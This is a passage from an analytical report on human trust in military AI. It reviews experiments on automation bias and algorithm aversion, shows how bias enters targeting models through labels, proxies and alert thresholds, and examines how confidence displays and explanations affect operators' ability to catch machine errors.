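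If first answers were again as accurate as in practice, cadets' first answers would have been right in about 199 of those trials. That leaves about 59 in which the advice could have corrected them, and they would have rejected it in about 30. The same arithmetic for civilians gives about 382 such trials and 304 rejections. On these assumptions, cadets rejected useful corrections about half the time and civilians about four-fifths of the time. The cadet estimate is fragile, since a dozen more or fewer trials with right advice would change it substantially. Still, the groups could differ even though their rates of "aversion" are nearly equal. The paper's other conclusion, that people in both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, has the same weakness.

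The study acknowledges a related limitation, which is that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. The overall rates at which participants switched answers also differ between the tables (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians) and the text (6.5% and 11.6%), with no explanation. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both, but neither pair of figures is safe to quote as an absolute rate.

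According to the rates in the paper's text, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when their adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Civilians of the same age and education barely responded to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was human. A test organisation would hope for the cadets' response, but it could not help them in this experiment because both advisers were set up to be wrong equally often.

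Cadets' attitudes were similarly mixed. They were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and see benefits in it, but also to worry that it was dangerous. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Yet cadets scored slightly higher on the overall index of trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59 for civilians. From that index alone, a commander would have expected cadets to follow wrong advice at least as often as civilians did.

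### Did education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but concede that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) put the claim more strongly. But the study compared two existing groups, which differed in many ways besides their education, and gave neither any training.

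The academy selects its students, and the 236 cadets who took part were volunteers, 44.6% of those invited, who earned a small amount of course credit. The cadets all attended an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time large language models had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time does not matter much because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. This is a fair defence of the task but a weaker defence of the comparison, since experience with unreliable chatbots could have made people warier of a machine's answer by 2025.

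The difference in practice scores is more troubling. Cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, even though both groups had unlimited time and received feedback. Some civilians may have misunderstood the task or not tried very hard. If so, the study compared people who could identify the aircraft with people who could not, and who therefore had good reason to accept any advice.

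The regression supports a difference between the two groups but does not separate these explanations for it. Cadets had about 0.39 times the other group's odds of following wrong advice. After controlling for group, neither AI background nor practice score predicted the error, so there is no sign that people with more knowledge of AI or more skill at the task made fewer such errors within each group. The regression does not rule out either explanation, however, because the cadets made only 20 such errors in total and the index of AI background is crude.

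Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets, whose AI background averages 0.41 against the civilians' 0.25, are further along the earlier study's curve towards sound judgement. The raw averages support this, since they show reliance peaking near 0.22. But the earlier study's regression puts the peak at about 0.42, so the average cadet should be close to the point of greatest reliance. The two studies weighted the parts of the index differently, which makes any exact comparison doubtful, but the cadets' low switching rate still gives at least as much reason to question the curve as to accept it.

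Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the findings suggest such training could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants, reservists and mid-career officers could behave differently. To find out whether a course on AI reduces the error, researchers would have to randomly assign similar soldiers to take it or not, then test both groups on the same day.

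The task also left out some of the conditions in which over-reliance is most likely. Participants always gave their own answer first, which encourages independent judgement, whereas many real displays show the machine's answer straight away. The adviser was right only about half the time, and participants never learned whether it had been right, so they could not develop the complacency that grows over months of using an accurate machine. They also could not make omission errors, because in the condition without advice they had no chance to reconsider. The study therefore did not test whether an analyst would overlook an aircraft because the software drew no box around it.

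### When the decision is a strike

Two experiments with serving personnel used decisions with more at stake than calling an aircraft "enemy" in a survey, which harms no one even in the fictional scenario. Both found people more cautious about the machine.

The larger study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It tested a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

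*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work, which Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

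These results seriously challenge the common assumption that soldiers will simply approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers have often repeated that assumption without evidence and have overlooked research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also cautions that the results come from a single study with clear limitations.

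If officers approve fewer strikes on a machine's information than on a colleague's, they prefer the colleague, but the comparison does not show which source deserved more confidence or whether they approved the right strikes. The preference could be good judgement, if the officers had more reason to trust the colleague. They could also be averse to the machine and still let most of its mistakes through, for example by approving 70% of its bad recommendations and 80% of a colleague's. To measure automation bias in the sense of following wrong advice, an experiment has to include recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how many the officers approve.

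Participants may also behave more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Schneier's post, and it applies to every experiment in this field. A person who considers a handful of scenarios for a study has time to worry about civilians, but may not have that time at the end of a night shift with dozens of recommendations waiting.

Still, other work suggests that the finding is not limited to one army. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations that required decisions about lethal force, and recorded their actions rather than relying on surveys alone. They concluded that people who work with an AI-based decision-support system may sometimes ignore its data, although most researchers assume that they give it some weight. Ignoring the system avoids automation bias but also prevents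 it from helping users avoid mistakes.

West Point cadets identifying aircraft treated human and AI advisers almost alike, while Israeli personnel deciding on strikes preferred human sources, most strongly when many civilians were at risk. These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the difference in stakes could explain them. Nationality, experience in a current war, or the design of the replica could also explain them, and no experiment has yet varied the stakes while holding these constant.

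### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied which features of an AI system make senior officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a *conjoint experiment*, which asks people to judge descriptions that vary in several ways at once. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. A computer randomly chose the platform, purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and of friendly soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the form of regulation, and the other countries using the technology. Officers rated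 their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each changed the average rating.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the highest number of deaths than when it caused at most two. On the original scale, that is a drop of more than one point, for example from "trust" to below neutral. Raising precision from the lowest level tested to the highest increased trust by 0.11. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with an arrangement in which a human kept some control, and international regulation increased it by 0.09 compared with none. Officers also trusted the technology somewhat more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the system worked on the ground, in the air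 or in space, or by whether China and Russia also had it.

The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones, so their trust did not simply increase with human control. Average trust was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. One respondent wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

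Lushenko takes his results as evidence against the view that military personnel defer to machines without thinking. They show that officers have considered and fairly consistent opinions about AI. When he repeated one scenario at the end of the survey, their answers matched their earlier ones 87% of the time. But people with considered opinions can still act carelessly, as the radiologists did when they rated AI advice lower than human advice and followed it anyway. Lushenko also notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that accompany real crises.

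The scenarios included how many civilians the technology killed and how much it contributed to the mission, whereas an officer in an operations room has to decide before either is known. Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about advice to leaders at the strategic level, although the scenario describes a technology used by forces in a war. He argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level, but accepts that others may want to test this directly. Designers and commanders can most safely use his results as a guide to which systems officers will be willing to adopt, rather than to how well officers would use them.

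### Trials of planning and triage

Surveys can recruit many people, but they reduce the work to a few clicks. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) were closer to a real job because they had people and software produce plans for air operations. In the third trial, DASH 3, the best machine-generated plans were 97% viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

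This result compares a machine with people, not a human-machine team with people. In the terms of the airfield example, 97% is an estimate of *p*, the accuracy of the software by itself. It does not measure how often an officer given those plans would choose a viable one, or would notice the three in a hundred that were not. The comparison also favours the machine by setting its best plans against human plans in general.

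By the break-even rule from the airfield example, a planner who spoils one viable plan in a hundred must repair almost a third of the unviable ones before a human check is worthwhile on accuracy alone. People who produce viable plans only half the time might struggle to do that, though they might be better at judging a finished plan than at writing one. A trial could test this by giving the same problems to teams with the software, teams without it, and the software alone.

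How to interpret the human result of 48% also depends on whether the participants were experienced planners working with familiar tools or were new to the task or the simulated conflict. An unhurried exercise would overstate the performance of people who make mistakes under fire, while an artificial deadline could understate that of people who normally work in a practised staff. Whether a plan is "viable" is also a judgement, which depends on who assessed the plans and whether they knew which ones came from the machine. The trial is good evidence that software can produce usable plans quickly in a controlled setting, but much weaker evidence of how well a staff would plan with it.

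In medical triage, experts may disagree about the right answer. A medic with two badly wounded soldiers and one evacuation place can justify evacuating either one. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, studies algorithms for such decisions and whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm whose priorities resemble their own. In October 2025 Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, ran a trial within the programme on medics' willingness to delegate triage.

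Delegation goes further than accepting advice, because the medic gives up the decision instead of reviewing a recommendation. It is also harder to evaluate than the aircraft task, where a researcher can count how often people followed a wrong identification. When there is no agreed answer, a high rate of delegation could mean that medics recognised a sound algorithm, or that they were glad to hand over a terrible choice. Similar priorities could even make matters worse, because a medic who neglects the same kind of casualty as the algorithm would see nothing to object to in its choices.

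## How does human bias enter a model while it is being built?

The cadets, officers and planners in these experiments received advice from systems that other people had designed. Building a model also takes many judgements, and operators see few of them. Suppose an army fighting insurgents in a rural district wants software to monitor its drone video. The model scores each group of people in view from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be hostile, and alerts an analyst when the score passes a threshold.

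In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) identify three sources of skewed outputs that harm some groups of people more than others. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and attitudes and reaches the model through its data. Technical bias comes from engineering constraints and choices. Emergent bias arises when particular users work with the system in a particular setting. Preexisting and technical bias can both be present before an analyst sees any alerts.

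### Choosing the problem and the footage

The army's requirement is to find "hostile" groups. Commanders need to know which groups are hostile, but video shows only clothes, movements and objects, from which somebody has to infer hostility. A requirement to find mortar tubes would be narrower, but the tubes can be seen on video. Experts at a 2025 workshop made a similar point about buildings, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. A temporary command post, unlike a weapons store, is not military by nature but only because of what people do there, and an assessment leaves more room for bias the more it depends on human behaviour.

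The requirement also determines which mistakes people look for. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes how a system may cause harm by mistaking civilians for threats or by failing to detect them at all. If the army asks only for a model that detects hostile groups, its engineers may never measure how often the model misses civilians.

Developers also build assumptions about the adversary into a model. Bode and Bhila point out that the Pentagon's Project Maven began as an aid to labelling data for the campaign against ISIS, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind. SIPRI notes that a model trained only on images of male fighters may miss female ones. An insurgent group that noticed this could send women to lay its mines.

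The engineers then need footage, and the cheapest source is the army's own archive. Drones recorded it where commanders expected trouble, so it covers some villages for hundreds of hours and others hardly at all. Most clips of attacks might come from a northern valley, while the engineers take their clips of ordinary life from a market town near the base. The model could then score well by recognising the shape of northern roofs, without learning anything about attacks. It would later raise false alerts when northern farmers walked past their houses.

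Archives also omit or under-represent some people. A model recognises a category less reliably when its training data contain few examples of it, a problem called *class imbalance*. A model trained without images of people in wheelchairs may not detect them, and war makes this gap worse. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities rises from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict, so footage from before the fighting under-represents them. Cleaning the data may remove still more people. For example, an engineer might delete clips of women at a well as "unimportant", although they show part of normal life.

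### Labels that turn suspicion into fact

Annotators mark each clip "hostile" or "not hostile", though few can know which label is correct. They may have an intelligence analyst's note saying "probable insurgents, digging", but the labelling tool offers only those two labels, so the dataset records the analyst's suspicion as fact. Bode and Bhila see the same problem in "kill lists", whose labels for terrorist suspects are likely to contain racial and religious stereotypes. For example, a system could be built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist.

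In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 80 show insurgents. The annotators mark 100 clips hostile, of which 60 show insurgents and 40 show civilians, and they miss the other 20 insurgent clips. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them. Its true *precision*, the share of its hostile labels that are right, would be 60%, and its true *recall*, the share of insurgent clips it finds, would be 75%. If the annotators expect insurgents to be young men, many of the 40 civilian clips they marked hostile probably show young men.

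Having two people label each clip independently would reveal some of the doubt. Suppose each marks 100 of the 1,000 clips hostile, but they agree on only 60 of these. They also agree on 860 ordinary clips, so their raw agreement is 92%, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each marked a tenth of the clips at random would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

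κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators disagreed on 80 of the 140 clips that at least one of them called hostile.

Engineers can find doubtful labels by checking where annotators disagree, but this misses the errors that annotators share. Two annotators from the same unit who have just had the same briefing could agree on nearly every label and share the same false idea of what an insurgent looks like. SIPRI recommends more varied teams for collecting and labelling data, helped by gender and cultural advisers who know the area. It warns that this is only for show if the people brought in have no power to change anything, and it does not measure how much such teams reduce labelling errors.

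### Proxies for an enemy nobody can see

A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for something no one can measure directly. Armies used proxies for hostility long before machine learning. An earlier SIPRI background paper (2024) mentions the assumption that men of a certain age in a specific location are lawful targets. Scholars of counterinsurgency and drone warfare had already examined this assumption.

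Bruun and Bo give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer might treat as a sign of enemy status although migrant workers use them heavily. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are insurgents, 900 are migrant workers and 9,000 are other civilians, and that 80% of the insurgents, 90% of the migrant workers and 10% of the other civilians use prepaid cards. A model that flagged everyone who used the cards would list 80 insurgents, 810 migrant workers and 900 other civilians. Fewer than one in twenty people on the list would be insurgents, and migrant workers, who are 9% of the adults, would make up 45% of it.

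Developers would normally combine several proxies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli database that ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. According to the paper, which relies mainly on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, the risk score draws on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. But migrant workers and families fleeing the fighting also move often.

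Suppose that 70% of insurgents, 70% of migrant workers and 5% of other civilians in the invented district have moved recently, regardless of which phone they use. Requiring both signs leaves 56 insurgents, 567 migrant workers and 45 others. A developer might report an improvement because the share of insurgents on the list has almost doubled, to about 8%, but migrant workers now make up 85% of the list.

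Deleting age, sex or occupation from the data does not prevent bias, because a model can find correlations its designers did not intend. Height, gait and the hour at which someone leaves home could together stand in for all three. The risk also depends on the type of system. Wood and colleagues expect few biases about appearance from software that analyses intercepted speech, for example, but such software may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

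Lawyers disagree about how specific a target profile has to be. Some of the experts SIPRI cites think broad profiles conflict with the duty to judge each person's status individually and in context. Others think the law of armed conflict gives armies wide discretion. SIPRI argues that a criterion would fall outside that discretion if it were unreasonable and produced foreseeable, systematic errors. An army that had done the calculation about prepaid phones would struggle to argue that the resulting errors were unforeseeable. SIPRI also argues that careless selection of data could itself breach the duty to take precautions.

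### Where to set the alert threshold

The model produces scores, and somebody has to choose the score at which it alerts the analyst. Let *s* be the probability that a group is hostile, *M* the cost of missing a threat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *s* × *M*, and alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × *F*. Alerting is therefore the better choice when

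*s* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The threshold should be 0.1 if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed threat. The table applies these thresholds to an invented test of 1,000 clips, 60 of which show threats, and gives the less serious error a weight of one.

| Threshold | Threats missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 9 times as bad | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a false alarm is 4 times as bad |
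|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 130 | 50 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 190 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 3 | 300 | 36 | 45 |

Every row uses the same model, and engineering skill alone cannot show which row is best. That depends on how bad a missed ambush is relative to a false alarm. Engineers who leave the threshold at the software's default of 0.5 treat the two errors as equally bad, whether or not they mean to.

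The right balance between false alarms and missed threats depends on what follows an alert. If the analyst just looks at the video again, a false alarm wastes a minute, although after a long run of them the analyst may ignore the next alert. If an alert tends to end in a strike, a false alarm can kill a family. Missed ambushes mostly harm soldiers on patrol and mistaken strikes mostly harm civilians, so people who speak for only one of these groups are likely to set the balance in its favour. SIPRI treats it as an open question how certain the law requires someone to be when verifying a target with AI. Commanders and their legal advisers are better placed than a software team to choose the balance, and to change it when the army puts the model to a new use.

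The formula also assumes that *s* is a true probability of hostility, but a model trained on the annotators' labels estimates, at best, the probability that an annotator would have called the group hostile. Choosing the threshold carefully cannot correct this. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates a smaller problem with hard cut-offs, using a light that turns green above 50% and red below it. Tiny changes in the input can flip the light back and forth. Designers can make an alert steadier by keeping it on until the score falls well below the threshold.

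### Tests that flatter the model

Testers choose the clips used to judge a model before its release, and they may be tempted to drop those that nobody could label with confidence, which are the ones where an analyst would most need help. Suppose two annotators agreed on 920 of 1,000 clips and disagreed on the other 80, whose correct labels someone then established by other means. A model that is right on 95% of the agreed clips and 60% of the disputed ones scores 92.2% on the full set, but 95% if testers drop the disputed clips.

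Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a similar flaw in the testing of Aegis, the air-defence system aboard the USS Vincennes when the ship shot down the airliner. On the test ranges, threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft left the immediate area when a test was about to start. Crews could work out roughly where and when the threat would appear and what it would be. Government auditors also found that the contractor's test site was on land, could not fire missiles, and used a different version of the system from the fielded one. The auditors had finished their interviews months before the ship shot down the airliner, so hindsight can hardly explain their criticism.

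Confirmation bias could make testers less likely to notice such gaps. A tester who has worked on the drone model for a year expects it to succeed. If it misses an ambush, she may blame a dirty lens and discard the clip, and she has no reason to check whether a correct alert depended on the roofs. Ding's cases record what organisations did rather than what testers believed, so they are only indirect evidence that this happens.

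The evidence on money and schedules is more direct. In user tests, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system was prone to error. The Army fielded it anyway because, as he recalled, it had "already spent all this money". Auditors reported that during earlier work on Patriot, the Army had started production even though tests had identified major problems.

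### Counting on the operator

Ding, a political scientist, argues that many accidents blamed on crews stem from how the military bought its software years earlier. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, developers fix the requirements first and hear from operators only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. A former naval officer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours. He had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Vincennes crew later reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

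A wrong assumption about users contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991, when a Patriot system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the system's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the system for so long without restarting it.

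Developers can also be too optimistic about what an operator will catch. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Training exercises had already revealed the system's trouble telling friend from foe. Testers had also found that it could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles. The developers had not corrected this fault, and operator training did not cover it. Crews were supposed to handle the software's mistakes, and in one of the shootdowns the crew had about a minute to decide.

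The team building the drone model could make the same mistake by accepting more false alarms because an analyst reviews every alert. The team would be assuming that the analyst's ability to spot errors is fixed, and overlooking the threats and civilians that the model never marked.

Ding's cases are all American and involve conventional software rather than machine learning. He also accepts that several causes overlapped in each; the Patriot crews, for instance, were inexperienced. His claim that better development would have made the accidents less likely is plausible, but four case studies cannot show how much less likely.

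### Reducing bias before release

Advice on bias in military AI rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that less research covered military uses. SIPRI's 2025 report draws on published work, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. These sources give good reasons to look for bias in the places they name, but they do not show how common it is in fielded systems or which remedy removes most of it.

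Documentation is the easiest place to start. Experts told SIPRI that operators should know what the training data represented, how people labelled them, how developers trained the system and how it performed in tests. For the drone model, a page stating that nearly all the attack clips came from the northern valley would warn an analyst in the south. Companies may refuse to disclose such details, though some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data. Many military systems also build on general-purpose models from private developers, who may not have known where an army would use them.

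UNIDIR (2024) recommends auditing military systems for bias and funding representative datasets, separated by gender, to fill gaps in the data. But representative data about a district's minorities have to come from those minorities, and Bruun and Bo warn that collecting them can mean more surveillance of the civilians the data should protect.

Operators in the design team could correct false assumptions about users while changes are still easy to make. For example, an analyst could tell the engineers that nobody re-examines an alert during a shift change. Ding's favourable example is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that developed its tools through repeated trials with users. When its planning software faltered under the load of the 2021 Kabul airlift, the unit made several fixes within 12 hours, using comments from the people running the flights. This example covers only one 17-day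 operation and involves a planning tool, not a weapon. Operators also bring their own assumptions to the design. An analyst who has spent years looking for young men with rifles may ask for a model built to detect them.

Failure analysis at the design stage is meant to find problems before there is a system to test. Larwood and colleagues at the engineering company Synoptix propose a five-step method. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, then mark every point where one passes something to the other. They apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the specific system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The list covers what the person might do with an output (use it as intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it) and how the machine might go wrong. To check for bias, analysts ask whether the machine's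 unacceptable outputs have a persistent structure.

The worked example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. In one failure, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. After several such cases, the controller may stop reading the recommendations or follow them without understanding. Working backwards, the analysts find two possible causes: unusual data at the edge of what the system was designed for, and recommendations that change with every small change in the input. Analysts doing the same exercise on the drone model would start from the alert, ask which civilians would repeatedly trigger it, and work back to the phones and the roofs.

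Larwood and colleagues offer the method as a starting point and do not test whether teams that use it find more faults than teams that do not. The method also depends on its users' imagination, because someone has to think of migrant workers before asking how often they buy prepaid phones.

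## Which interface designs help operators catch a machine's errors?

A careful design review removes some faults before a system is built, but others will reach the operator's screen. Designers can choose what the screen shows, when it appears, and which cases the operator sees. A good design leads operators to correct more of the machine's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones, but many designs achieve only one of these.

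*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

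Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

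Neither a confidence display nor an explanation made a significant difference on average. But the experiments varied so much that a design could help in one task and harm in another. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 newer papers on generative AI and estimates the shortfall against the better performer at *g* = −0.35. AI agents selected and coded those papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step, so the agreement between the two reviews is more reliable than the exact figure.

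### Why a displayed "95%" misleads

Suppose a detector scans satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Its *sensitivity* is 95%, meaning that it raises an alert for 95% of launchers. Its *specificity* is also 95%, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of other vehicles. Of 10,000 vehicles in the images, 1%, or 100, are launchers. The detector flags 95 of these, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 other vehicles, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are right, or about 16%. As a formula,

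P(launcher given an alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The "95%" beside an alert is the chance that the software raises an alert when the vehicle is a launcher. An operator will probably read it as the chance that this vehicle is a launcher. The two numbers differ because launchers are rare, which the 95% doesn't reflect. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, since software that never raised an alert would classify 99% of the vehicles correctly.

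| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Launchers flagged per 10,000 vehicles | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The last row shows how the misleading number can arise. If engineers test or train a detector on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 95% of its alerts on those images are right. The same detector produces mostly false alerts over a district where launchers are rare.

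The screen should show how likely an alert is to be correct in the operator's area, for example "about 1 in 6 alerts in this district is a launcher", with the date and source of the estimate. A separate line could show the chance that an unflagged vehicle is a launcher, which in this example is 5 in 9,410. An operator who knows both numbers can see that most alerts need a second look and that searching the unflagged vehicles would rarely find a launcher.

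Checking an alert with a second sensor can greatly change the probability that the object is a launcher. The first alert multiplies the odds of a launcher by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, which raises them from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. If a different sensor with the same error rates also gives an alert, the probability rises to about 78%. This holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently, and a good inflatable decoy might fool both.

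Many detectors also give each object its own score, but raw scores from neural networks are often poorly *calibrated*. If scores are calibrated, about 70% of the objects scored 70%, for example, are what the model labelled them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky describe a simple repair for a model that judged whether statements were true. They sorted its raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. An army could do the same with past alerts, but only if someone had established what the objects were. The share of objects that are launchers may also change overnight when a brigade moves, so an accurate display might have to give a range.

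This arithmetic identifies the right number to show. It does not establish that tired operators make better decisions when they see it.

### What people do with a confidence display

People respond to displayed confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing it led people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in breast-cancer diagnosis, low confidence reduced agreement with the software and lengthened the time to a diagnosis. This delay is sensible because the extra time goes to the doubtful cases, but an intelligence cell with 300 images waiting would still have to find that time.

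People can respond to the label even when it carries no information. Horowitz and Kahn's participants, like the West Point cadets, changed their answers more often when the description of an adviser inspired more confidence, although the label had no bearing on accuracy. In the randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers also moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and the effect could persist after the AI was removed. For most users, this made their self-confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. When a commander asks an analyst how sure they are, the answer may therefore partly reflect the software's confidence.

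People can learn to interpret a misleading display if they find out how each case turned out. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answer was right using only the AI's confidence. They improved over repeated trials, even when the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant low accuracy. An analyst who never finds out whether a vehicle the system labelled a launcher was actually a lorry can't learn this way.

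Showing probabilities at a few broad levels may work as well as showing precise percentages. Agarwal and colleagues found that people were right 72.3% of the time with exact probabilities and 72.5% of the time with a "stoplight" display that gave only one of three values. The three values still appeared as probabilities, so the experiment did not test coloured lights or words such as "likely".

Some advice for consumer software would be risky in a military system. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) sensibly warns that a confidence value alone may not help people understand a result, but it also suggests that designers generally avoid showing low-confidence results. On the airfield screen, that would remove the boxes around the doubtful aircraft, which are the analyst's only prompt to look there.

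### When explanations help and when they mislead

Showing operators an explanation with each answer can make wrong answers more persuasive. The explanation might be a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the model, or a written reason such as "swept wings, four engines". Developers hope operators will use it to notice faulty reasoning and reject the answer, but checking every explanation takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve this impression.

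An explanation can also strengthen anchoring, because an analyst who reads "swept wings" may well see them in a blurred image. Romeo and Conti concluded from the 35 studies they reviewed that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

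Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026) measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a panel is missing from a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

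In two further experiments, different groups of 20 people received different kinds of support. One experiment reused the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them.

| Task and support | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
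|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability for every option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions, probability for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. People who saw explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. On the visual puzzles, people corrected the AI's errors least often when they saw explanations, though the differences between kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance. The explanations and the probabilities for the puzzles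 also came from different models, which makes their effects harder to compare.

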